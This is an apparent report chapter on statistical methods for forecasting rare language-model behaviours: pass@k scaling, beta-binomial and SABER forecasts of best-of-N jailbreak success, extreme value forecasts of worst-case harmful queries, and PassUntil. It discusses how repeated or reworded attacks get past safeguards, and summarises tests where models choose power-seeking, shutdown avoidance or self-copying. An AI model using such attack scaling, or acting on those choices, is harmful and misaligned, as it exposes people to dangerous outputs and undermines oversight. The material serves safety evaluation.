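Brown and colleagues gave open models up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If each attempt had had the same 0.02% chance of success on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them.

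For most models and tasks, the results roughly followed

pass@k ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b)),

with a and b fitted to the data. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found the same pattern for harmful requests. When pass@k is close to 1, the formula says that the share of unsolved tasks falls as a power of k, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor.

This is odd, because the chance that a single task stays unsolved is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that individual tasks behave this way, and showed that the power law comes from averaging over tasks of different difficulty. The table gives the chance that a task is still unsolved.

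| Success rate p | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Average when p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.10% |

After k attempts, the tasks that remain unsolved are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k. If success rates are spread evenly, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many tasks unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate across tasks falls as a power law in k with exponent b if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and that under mild conditions only densities with this shape near zero produce such a power law. A smaller b means that more tasks have tiny success rates, so the average failure rate falls more slowly with more attempts.

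The power law can't continue forever on a finite set of tasks, because eventually only the hardest solvable task matters, and its chance of staying unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Llama 3 8B departed from the power law in Hughes and colleagues' data because every harmful request succeeded within the attempts allowed, which left no tail of very hard ones. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that attack success follows a clean power law, and attributes a reported switch to exponential behaviour at large N to the limited size of the datasets.

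### Fitting the spread of success rates

The obvious way to forecast is to fit a straight line to the measured points on logarithmic axes and extend it, but the points violate two assumptions of ordinary regression. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the points aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that their precision varies with k.

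The line can also fit the wrong part of the curve. For example, 95% of tasks might have success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, while the other 5% follow a Beta(0.1, 1) distribution, which puts much more weight near zero. Then 12.4% of the tasks would be unsolved after 10 attempts and 3.9% after 100. A line through these two points predicts 0.4% at 10,000 attempts, but the true figure is 1.9%, because by then most of the unsolved tasks come from the small group of hard ones.

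Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. For a task with s successes in b attempts, the probability of that count is

(b choose s) × B(s + α, b − s + β)/B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all tasks, finds the α and β that make the product largest, and forecasts

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β).

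This *beta-binomial* fit uses the raw counts, so it treats zero successes in ten attempts as weak evidence of a low rate rather than proof of a zero rate. It also allows different numbers of attempts per task. Schaeffer and colleagues had fitted a similar distribution by sorting the observed rates into bins. Kazdan and colleagues found that this binning put too many tasks near zero, which made the forecasts too low at large k.

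The methods were tested on data from Brown and colleagues and from Hughes and colleagues, which contain 10,000 recorded attempts per task. Each method used roughly one to 100 attempts per task to forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000. The beta-binomial fit, combined with a plan for allocating attempts, came closest to the recorded results across the models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods' errors.

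Some of these tasks are mathematics and programming problems, so this is evidence about success at hard tasks as well as about harmful answers. The comparison with the straight line is a little unfair, though, because the line often predicted pass rates above 100%, which the curve used by Brown and colleagues and by Hughes and colleagues can't do.

### Spending more attempts on the hardest tasks

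Whether a task has a success rate of 25% or 75% makes almost no difference to pass@1,000, because a thousand attempts will solve it either way. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, and break ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts.

They also derive the best allocation for a simpler estimator if the success rates were already known. The number of attempts for each task should be proportional to

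√(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)),

which is largest at p = 1/(2k). For k = 1,000, that is a rate of one in 2,000, and such a task should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with a rate of 1%. Tasks with far smaller rates should get fewer again, since they will probably stay unsolved anyway. The practical rule can't recognise those tasks, so it keeps spending attempts on them.

In one simulation, half the tasks had a success rate of 30% and the other half were impossible, so pass@1,000 was 50%. When attempts were divided equally among the tasks, the forecasts were too high, because a few failures weren't enough to tell an impossible task from a hard one. With the adaptive plan, the forecasts quickly approached 50%. On the real data, however, Kazdan and colleagues found it hard to separate the benefit of the plan from that of the better fit. The plan also helps little when most tasks are hard,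 because there are few easy tasks to take attempts from. Most tasks are likely to be hard when an evaluator tests for a dangerous ability that a model barely has.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the beta-binomial fit to harmful requests in a method called SABER. For large N, the Beta distribution implies

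ASR@N ≈ 1 − C·N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. The version that usually worked best, the *anchored* estimator, replaces C with the success rate measured at n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

If 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, 60% have not yet succeeded. If α is 0.3, increasing the attempts to 10,000 multiplies that 60% by (100/10,000)^0.3, or about 0.25. About 15% of requests should then still be unsuccessful, so the forecast success rate is about 85%.

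The same factor applies to a single request, so one that has failed 100 times has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once by the 10,000th attempt. This is the same Bayesian calculation as in the first section, which gave 90% with the Jeffreys prior (α = 0.5). Here the prior comes from the results on other requests, which is better than choosing one by convention, provided this request resembles the others.

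The forecast depends heavily on α. With α = 0.2 it would be 76%, and with α = 0.4 it would be 90%. The number of attempts needed to reach 95% varies much more: about 50,000 when α is 0.4, 400,000 when it is 0.3 and 25 million when it is 0.2. (Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small α means fast growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

SABER was tested on 159 harmful requests in 12 combinations of two target models, three attack methods and two judges. The reference success rates came from 10,000 attempts per request. The anchored estimator had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points when it used 100 attempts to forecast the success rate at 1,000. The paper's introduction gives this error as 1.25, but its abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 errors in its results table.

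A simple baseline, which is not hard to beat, had a mean error of 12.04 points. It used each request's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, so it predicted that any request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed.

The average error is also small partly because some cases were easy to forecast. In half the combinations, more than 97% of requests had succeeded by 1,000 attempts, which leaves little room for error in percentage points. The error can still be large relative to the share of requests that had not succeeded. In one combination that share was 1.3%, while the forecast was 3.6%. The worst forecast was that 82.5% of requests would succeed, when 88.6% did. All these tests extend the number of attempts tenfold, so they don't directly support the hundredfold extrapolation in the example above.

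SABER underestimates success more often than it overestimates it, and underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety test. Hughes and colleagues extrapolated a power law from 1,000 attempts to 7,200 and report errors of 6.3% for image inputs and 2.5% for audio. Their forecasts were also consistently too low for the models that proved most vulnerable.

### When more attempts reverse a ranking

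Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method succeeded more often than another on a single attempt, but the second was ahead by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the first had succeeded on 75% of requests and the second on 93%. Feng and colleagues' fitted distributions imply single-attempt success rates of about 27% for the first and 15% for the second, with α values of 0.16 and 0.37. The first method worked well on some requests and almost never on many others, while the second had a modest chance on most requests.

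Extra attempts can also erase a difference in success rate between two models. Milletarì and Kundu tested an AI agent on about 500 business tasks, such as bookings and banking support, before and after further training. Training raised the average single-attempt success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of task. With 20 attempts per task, the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The training had mainly made the agent more consistent at tasks it could already do.

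A comparison of two models at one attempt may therefore mislead an evaluator who is worried about someone trying thousands of times.

### Impossible tasks and very rare successes

A Beta distribution gives no probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so every forecast based on it approaches 100% as attempts increase, even if some tasks are impossible. A task can be impossible for a trivial reason. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B fell short of 100% on a set of school mathematics problems because the answer key was wrong for one of them.

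The natural fix, which Feng and colleagues describe, is to assume that a share π of the tasks is impossible, so that the forecast levels off at 1 − π. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) needed this extension for a set of attacks in which many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts. The model still fitted badly, because some of the other requests succeeded nearly every time and the rest only rarely, and a single Beta distribution couldn't represent both groups. In Feng and colleagues' data, the Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations.

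π is hard to estimate because 100 straight failures are almost as likely on a task with a success rate of one in a million as on an impossible one. Even with 10,000 attempts per problem in Brown and colleagues' data, Llama-3-70B never solved 87 of 140 competition programming problems, and nobody can tell from the counts how many of these it could eventually solve.

Adding more tasks doesn't make up for having too few attempts at each. If a model attempts each of a vast number of tasks once and succeeds at half of them, every task might have a 50% success rate, making pass@2 75%, or half the tasks might be certain and half impossible, making pass@2 50%. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that with n attempts per task, the success counts determine only the averages across tasks of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, where p is a task's success rate.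 Pass@k depends on powers up to p^k, so when k is greater than n, different sets of success rates can produce identical counts but different values of pass@k. In special cases, the counts are compatible with only one value of pass@k.

Singh and Singh calculated how much this matters, using the success rates in Brown and colleagues' data. The table gives every value of the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts that is compatible with the counts. It assumes an unlimited number of tasks, so there is no sampling noise.

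| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts per task | Range from 64 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| School mathematics, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Competition programming, Llama-3-70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

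The ranges from 64 attempts are narrow, but a real evaluation has a limited number of tasks, and the noise in their success counts makes the uncertainty much larger. The main difficulty comes from tasks with success rates between about 1/k and 1/n, where the model may well fail all n attempts but succeed at least once in k. This range widens as k grows relative to n.

Results from a few attempts can leave the success rate over many attempts very uncertain. If an evaluator knows only that a model solves 1% of a large set of tasks at least once in 100 attempts, pass@10,000 could be anywhere from 1% to about 63%. It would be 1% if the other tasks are impossible, and 63% if every task has a success rate of about one in 10,000. The number of successes on each task would help to distinguish these cases, but 99% of the tasks would show no successes in either.

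Feng and colleagues found in a simulation that dividing 10,000 attempts among about 1,000 requests, with ten attempts each, gave the most precise estimate of α. That is good advice if success rates follow a Beta distribution. If they may not, the evaluator needs more attempts per request to check that assumption.

The assumption failed badly on the school mathematics problems. Singh and Singh's beta-binomial fit, based on 64 attempts per problem, predicted that the unsolved share after 1,000 attempts would be 0.001%, but it was about 0.2%. One of the 127 problems had a success rate of 0.13% and all the others had rates above 20%, so a smooth curve fitted to the whole set gave almost no probability to a rate that low. On the competition mathematics problems, the fit instead overstated the unsolved share, by 33% for one model and 43% for the other.

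### Attempts that learn from earlier failures

All these forecasts assume that each attempt starts afresh with the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which a model reflects on its mistakes, repairs its code after an error message or adapts a jailbreak to the last refusal, although capable agents and determined attackers use all of these methods.

Suppose an agent starts with a success rate of 0.1%, and what it learns doubles that rate after every 100 failures. Its chance of succeeding within 500 attempts is 96%, compared with 39% without learning. An evaluator who saw only the first 100 attempts could not tell the two agents apart. Dependence between attempts can also reduce the chance of success, for example if a failed login locks the account.

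*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes a problem with using pass@k for agents that operate ordinary software. Pass@k was designed for computer programs, which an evaluator can test in isolation. An agent's run changes the state of the application, so the next run may start from a different state. The paper also notes that, on a benchmark that never changes, pass@k equals the success rate of a program that stores one successful run and replays it. Pass@k is therefore a poor measure of reliability, though an attacker who needs to break in only once may not need a reliable agent.

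An evaluator can restore independence by counting the whole learning process as one attempt. The agent starts from a clean state, learns from up to 500 failures, and receives a single score for the whole process. Kaur treats an expert's series of probes the same way. But each attempt then uses up to 500 times the resources, which leaves far fewer results to extrapolate from.

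## Extreme value forecasts of the worst query in a large deployment

The forecasts in the previous section cover further attempts at tasks the evaluator has already tried. A deployed model also receives queries that nobody tested, and a few of them may be far more likely than the tested ones to produce a harmful answer. If an evaluator tests 1,000 queries and users then send 100,000, the most dangerous query will very likely come from a user.

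In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst query in a large deployment will be. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They measure the probability that each tested query elicits the target behavior, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities. All their tests concern harmful answers or misaligned choices, not rare success at hard tasks.

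### Why the largest values follow a pattern

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record.

If a million values are divided into 1,000 batches of 1,000, the highest value overall is also the highest of the 1,000 batch maxima. If the batch maxima follow a limiting curve, taking the maximum of many of them can only shift or rescale that curve. Only three families of curves have this property, so under fairly general conditions the maximum of a large sample follows one of them.

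The three families differ in how the maximum grows with the sample size. In the Weibull case, the maximum approaches a ceiling, and each tenfold increase in the sample raises it by less than the one before. In the Gumbel case, each tenfold increase raises it by about the same amount, and in the Fréchet case, by more than the one before. The *tail index* ξ describes this shape and is negative for Weibull, zero for Gumbel and positive for Fréchet. Each tenfold increase in the sample raises the maximum by about 10^ξ times as much as the previous one.

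Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel case. They don't apply it to the elicitation probability p itself, which can't exceed 1, but to a score that can take any value:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p. If it rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in queries, then −log p shrinks by the same factor each time. Jones and colleagues justify this assumption by analogy with language model training, where the average of −log p on new text falls as a power of the amount of computation used. Drawing more queries and keeping the most effective one is also a kind of optimization, so they expect a similar law. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from tests.

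### From ten scores to a forecast

The evaluator estimates p for each of m queries, converts it to a score and keeps the ten highest. The highest of 1,000 scores counts as roughly a 1-in-1,000 query, the second highest as a 1-in-500 query, and so on. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, the Gumbel assumption says that for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The evaluator fits a and b to the ten points by ordinary regression. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, and reversing the transformation gives its elicitation probability:

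ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a, and pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Suppose the 1-in-100 query has a p of one in a million and the 1-in-1,000 query has a p of one in 10,000. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when queries become ten times rarer. Two more tenfold steps at that rate bring it to 4.1, so the forecast p for the 1-in-100,000 query is about 1.7%. Sampling each of the 1,000 tested queries once would probably produce no harmful answers, even though the larger deployment is forecast to include a query with a p that high.

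Jones and colleagues derive three measures of risk from the line:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the example, it is about 1.7% for 100,000 queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the line in the example gives about one query in 2.4 billion.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one answer is harmful when the model answers each of the n queries once. It equals 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i.

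Aggregate risk can be much higher than worst-query risk, because the small risks from many queries add up. If the pattern in the example holds for all queries, the aggregate risk over 100,000 of them is about 12%.

### Tests on harmful text

For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological threats. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit a particular piece of harmful information. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

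Sampling answers to millions of queries would have taken too much compute, so most of the tests used a proxy, the probability that the model writes one fixed sentence containing the information. A single pass through the model gives this probability exactly. It is much lower than the probability of a useful answer, because the model could word the same information in many other ways. For behaviour frequency, which needs larger probabilities, the tests used the probability of one key word, given the query and the start of the sentence.

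They repeatedly divided the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The baseline fits a normal curve to all the evaluation scores and uses it to predict the highest deployment scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. Its last two rows come from a test on misaligned choices, described below.

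| Forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The extreme value method did better than the baseline on every row. The baseline relies on the middle of the distribution, which also predicted the tail poorly when Wu and Hilton fitted a normal curve to logits. The baseline did worst on behaviour frequency because a moderate error in the height of the tail causes a huge error in the number of queries that pass a threshold.

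The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the result for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether a given forecast will be within a factor of ten.

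The extreme value method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Overestimating risk is the better bias for a safety test, but a third of the forecasts would still have given false reassurance.

Much of the error came from chance in which queries the evaluation set contained. When Jones and colleagues averaged the behaviour-frequency forecasts from many evaluation sets, the error fell from 0.8 to 0.4. An evaluator with only one set can't do this, and one with more queries would do better to fit them all together than to split them into sets and average the forecasts.

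### Tests with sampled answers

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that was closer to real misuse, in which they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the share that contained the key word anywhere. They used 10,000 queries per substance and sampled 100 answers to each query, or 500 where fewer than ten queries had produced any success. Forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast. When the highest probability was below 50% in the evaluation set but above 50% in deployment, the forecast exceeded 50% three times out of four.

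These errors are much smaller than those for the fixed sentence, partly because the probabilities were much larger. With 100 answers per query, the smallest nonzero rate the evaluator can observe is 1%, so a top score based on sampling can't be very low. The test also extrapolated at most a hundredfold. It supports forecasting from queries that sometimes work to queries that usually work, but is weak evidence about forecasts that start from rates near one in a million.

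At such rates, the method needs another way to measure p, because a query with no observed successes has no usable score. Only the ten highest scores matter, so the evaluator can stop sampling early from queries that look unpromising. Jones and colleagues also suggest importance sampling. Angell and colleagues propose using their importance sampling estimates in place of the fixed sentences, but haven't tested the combination.

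### Misaligned choices

The second group of tests used ordinary instructions rather than attempts at misuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up a model for a particular job. The prompts covered 21 fields, such as sales and medicine. The same model then answered 107 questions under these prompts. Each question offered two actions, one of which had the model seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose that action.

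The extreme value method's forecasts for the worst query had an average absolute error of 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Evaluators most need a forecast when no prompt in the evaluation set has raised the probability above 50%. In those cases the gap was smaller, with errors of 0.14 for the extreme value method and 0.18 for the baseline. Across all cases, the extreme value method underestimated the risk 24% of the time, and the baseline about 90% of the time.

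When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one measure of a prompt's effect, the two methods had similar errors. They also warn that a model's answers to artificial two-choice questions may not reflect what it does in open-ended work.

Another test used the forecasts to make a decision. A tester with a fixed budget must choose whether a cheaper or a more expensive model should write attack queries, with the goal of finding the most effective query. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and sample size, the forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. They were right 79% of the time when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100. The forecasts can therefore help when the models' results would be very different, but add little when they would be close.

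### How much ten points can tell

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the line this method fits is too steep on average, even if the Gumbel assumption is exactly right. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 query, but its true rarity averages about 1 in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. With a line fitted to ten points, the average forecast for a deployment 100 times larger than the evaluation set is the level expected for one 460 times larger. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that the method tends to overestimate, and does so more the further ahead it forecasts.

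Changing the formula can remove this bias, but not the random error. For an evaluation set of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate a typical error equivalent to getting the deployment size wrong by a factor of about 25. In the worked example, an error of that size would change the forecast from 1.7% to 0.07% or 10%.

The Gumbel assumption is a larger source of uncertainty. The standard error of an estimated tail index ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of points in the tail. With ten points it is about 0.3, although the formula is only a rough guide for so few. The table applies different tail indices to the worked example, keeping the same two starting points.

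| Tail index ξ | p of the 1-in-100,000 query | p of the 1-in-a-billion query |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.11% | 0.21% |
| −0.1 | 0.57% | 5.8% |
| 0 (Gumbel) | 1.7% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 44% | nearly 100% |

Ten scores are too few to distinguish these cases, so the forecast relies on the assumption that ξ is close to zero. The main evidence for that assumption is that forecasts on similar data have been accurate.

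Even a large sample can give a misleading estimate of the tail shape ξ. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gave four open models 30,000 prompts each and used a classifier to rate how toxic each continuation was. These ratings measure single outputs rather than elicitation probabilities, but the statistical problem is the same. The initial estimates of ξ were around 0.9 to 1.2, which suggested very heavy tails, but this was an artefact of ratings piling up just below their maximum of 1. After a transformation that removes the ceiling, as the ψ score does for probabilities, ξ was between −0.18 and 0, close to the Gumbel case.

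However, the estimates shifted whenever Zhou moved the threshold that defines the tail, with a standard deviation between 0.11 and 0.19 for each model. In an early run with 100 points in the tail, adding noise to a model appeared to raise ξ by 0.28, but the difference shrank to 0.009 with about 1,500 points. The early run had passed a standard test of fit. Zhou recommends estimating the tail index at many thresholds and reporting all the results. This would also be a sensible check on a forecast of elicitation probabilities.

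### Queries unlike those in the evaluation set

The line can only describe the kinds of query in the evaluation set. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusually effective trick. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the evaluation set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and a line through them cannot predict the trick's effect.

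Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates on real user prompts. They used about 85,600 prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and made each forecast from 44 prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size with the largest underestimate, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

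An evaluation set of 44 is smaller than any that Jones and colleagues used, so this is a harsh test. With larger sets, the direction of the error varied. For one small model on a similar set of prompts, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low on average when made from 1,000 prompts and slightly too high when made from 5,000. On most of the other measures, such as the length or toxicity of a reply, the forecasts were too high. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the method's errors will overstate the risk just because they usually did in the original tests.

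Jones and colleagues also assume that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Past usage or a small public trial could provide realistic queries. OpenAI already estimates how often its models misbehave by simulating deployment on such prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* points out that this simulation loses precision for the very rare events that extrapolation is meant to estimate.

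A realistic evaluation set isn't enough if a small share of deployment queries differ from it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical on common overall measures and still differ by any amount in the tail. Their analysis also suggests a partial remedy. If evaluators have grounds to believe that queries at every high level of risk are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the evaluation set, they can allow for the difference by forecasting for ten times as many queries, though the factor of ten is hard to justify.

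Users who adapt their queries to the model's replies break this assumption, as well as the previous section's assumption of independent attempts. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. A larger evaluation set doesn't help, because an adaptive attacker's later queries depend on a search that the evaluator never ran.

### Small changes in wording

Wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer even without a deliberate search for the worst phrasing, as the request about xenophobic attitudes showed earlier. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, rewrite 309 harmful requests, including that one, 25 times each. For another request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the worst rewrite raised the probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in seven million to about one in 700.

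To check the highest estimates, Angell and colleagues also took a subset of 100 requests and directly sampled 100 answers to the original and to the worst rewrite. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Original wording | Rewrite with the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

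The effect appears in newly sampled answers too, so an evaluation set with one wording per request would miss most of this variation.

Angell and colleagues then used the rewrites to predict risk on new queries. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

When F was estimated from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewrites, the predictions agreed well with the other 70% at several thresholds.

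This is an easier problem than the one Jones and colleagues addressed. The formula uses the observed distribution without extending its tail, so if no tested query exceeds τ, it predicts that no future query will. The random split also makes the test easier, because almost certainly every request had some of its 25 rewrites in each part. The result shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, but it may not do so for requests about new subjects.

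### Larger deployments

The longest forecasts that Jones and colleagues could check covered about three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast requires running the whole deployment. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six orders of magnitude. They expect this to need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but a forecast over that distance is very sensitive to the tail index ξ. In the worked example, the forecast for the worst query in a billion ranges from 6% to 97% for values of ξ between −0.1 and 0.1.

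One way to make the forecast more accurate is to change the model. Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small evaluation set and a larger simulated deployment, and trained the model to reduce the gap between the forecast and the true result. They tested this on a game in which a small model must keep a password secret. The squared error of the forecast on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak also fell sharply. A gentler version of the training reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three.

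Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative. A model could lower the probability that its reply starts with the password but still reveal it later in the reply. In the largest audit of the password game, an untrained model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, while the trained model never did. That rules out this problem in the password game, but the models had at most eight billion parameters, and the training needed many examples of the risky queries.

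Jones and colleagues also suggest that the developer keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release and refit the line as queries arrive. The sample then grows with the deployment and comes from real users, so the forecast doesn't have to extrapolate as far. The developer can use it to see that a failure is likely soon, but only once people are already using the model.

For dangerous capabilities, tasks take the place of queries, and evaluators have far fewer tasks than queries. With ten hacking tasks, the ten highest scores are all the scores, so an evaluator can learn little about the tail from them. Even 1,000 tasks would be hard to use if the model's success rates were around one in a million. Naive sampling would take about ten billion attempts to produce an expected ten successes per task, all before the evaluator could fit the line.

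## PassUntil: forecasting a larger model from pass rates near one in 100,000

A developer's models may all score zero on an ordinary test of a task even if their true success rates differ. If a small model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and a larger one once in 1,000, the developer may be able to forecast how a model larger than both will do. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first open test of this idea. It studied rare successes at harmless tasks that were hard for the models, rather than rare unwanted outputs.

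### Sampling until the model succeeds

Their method, PassUntil, doesn't fix the number of attempts in advance. The evaluator samples until the model has succeeded r times, which takes K attempts, and estimates the success rate as

PU = r/K.

Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2. If the model hadn't succeeded, they usually stopped after 100,000 attempts, or 10,000 for programming problems. Without a limit, a task takes r/p attempts on average, so most of the computation goes to the hard tasks, where it is needed. Statisticians call this method inverse binomial sampling. Mendo (2010), in *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling*, traces it to a 1945 paper by J. B. S. Haldane.

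The estimate r/K is the value of p that makes the observed K most probable, but it is too high on average. With r = 1, the average of 1/K is

p ln(1/p)/(1 − p).

If p is 0.0001, this comes to 0.00092, about nine times the true rate. A typical estimate is only about 1.4 times the true rate, but in one run out of ten an early success makes the estimate more than nine times the true rate. Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove the bias. With r = 2, the average is still about twice the true rate when p is small.

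For r of at least 2, the unbiased estimate is (r − 1)/(K − 1). If the second success comes on attempt 20,001, the estimate is one in 20,000, whereas r/K would give about one in 10,000. The unbiased estimate is still very noisy when r is 2, with a relative error of nearly 290% at p = 0.0001. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) cites a guarantee that, for r of at least 3, the squared relative error stays below 1/(r − 2) for any p. Twelve successes therefore keep the relative error below 32%, much like the ten-success rule for naive sampling.

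The bias may not have affected all of Hu and colleagues' results. Their appendix lists success rates for two programming problems, and every rate is a whole multiple of 1/1,600. One is 0.568125, which r/K can't equal if r is 1 or 2. The rates look like the fraction of successes in a fixed 1,600 attempts, which would be an unbiased estimate.

### From the loss law to a law for tasks

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text. For a single token, it is −ln of the probability the model gave to that token. Across models trained in a similar way, the average loss falls predictably with the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the network):

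L = c·N^(−α) + L₀,

where L₀ is the part that no model can remove. Hu and colleagues turn this into a law for success rates with four assumptions:

- The loss on each token of the correct answer follows its own law of this form.
- One way of writing the correct answer is so much likelier than the others that its probability is effectively the success rate.
- L₀ is zero for every token, so a large enough model would always succeed.
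- Every token improves at the same rate, so all the tokens share one α.

Under these assumptions, each token has a probability of exp(−cᵢ·N^(−α)), and multiplying these gives

PU = exp(−c·N^(−α)), where c is the sum of the cᵢ.

Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line: ln(−ln PU) = ln c − α ln N. Jones and colleagues applied the same transformation, with the opposite sign, to their most dangerous queries, using the number of queries where this equation uses model size.

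Suppose the success rate is 0.00001 at 0.1 billion parameters and 0.001 at 0.4 billion. Quadrupling the model's size then multiplies −ln PU by 0.6, from 11.5 to 6.9. Applying the same factor again gives 4.1 at 1.6 billion parameters, which is a forecast success rate of about 1.6%.

The forecast is fairly robust to noise in the smallest rate. If the 0.00001 comes from a single success in 100,000 attempts, its 95% interval spans a factor of about 220, but the forecast only ranges from 0.8% to 4.3%. Bias in both rates changes the forecast more. If the evaluator averaged 1/K over many tasks of equal difficulty, the two measured rates would be about 0.0001 and 0.007, and the forecast would be 6.5%. The same method would also measure the larger model at 6.7% instead of 1.6%, so the forecast would appear accurate.

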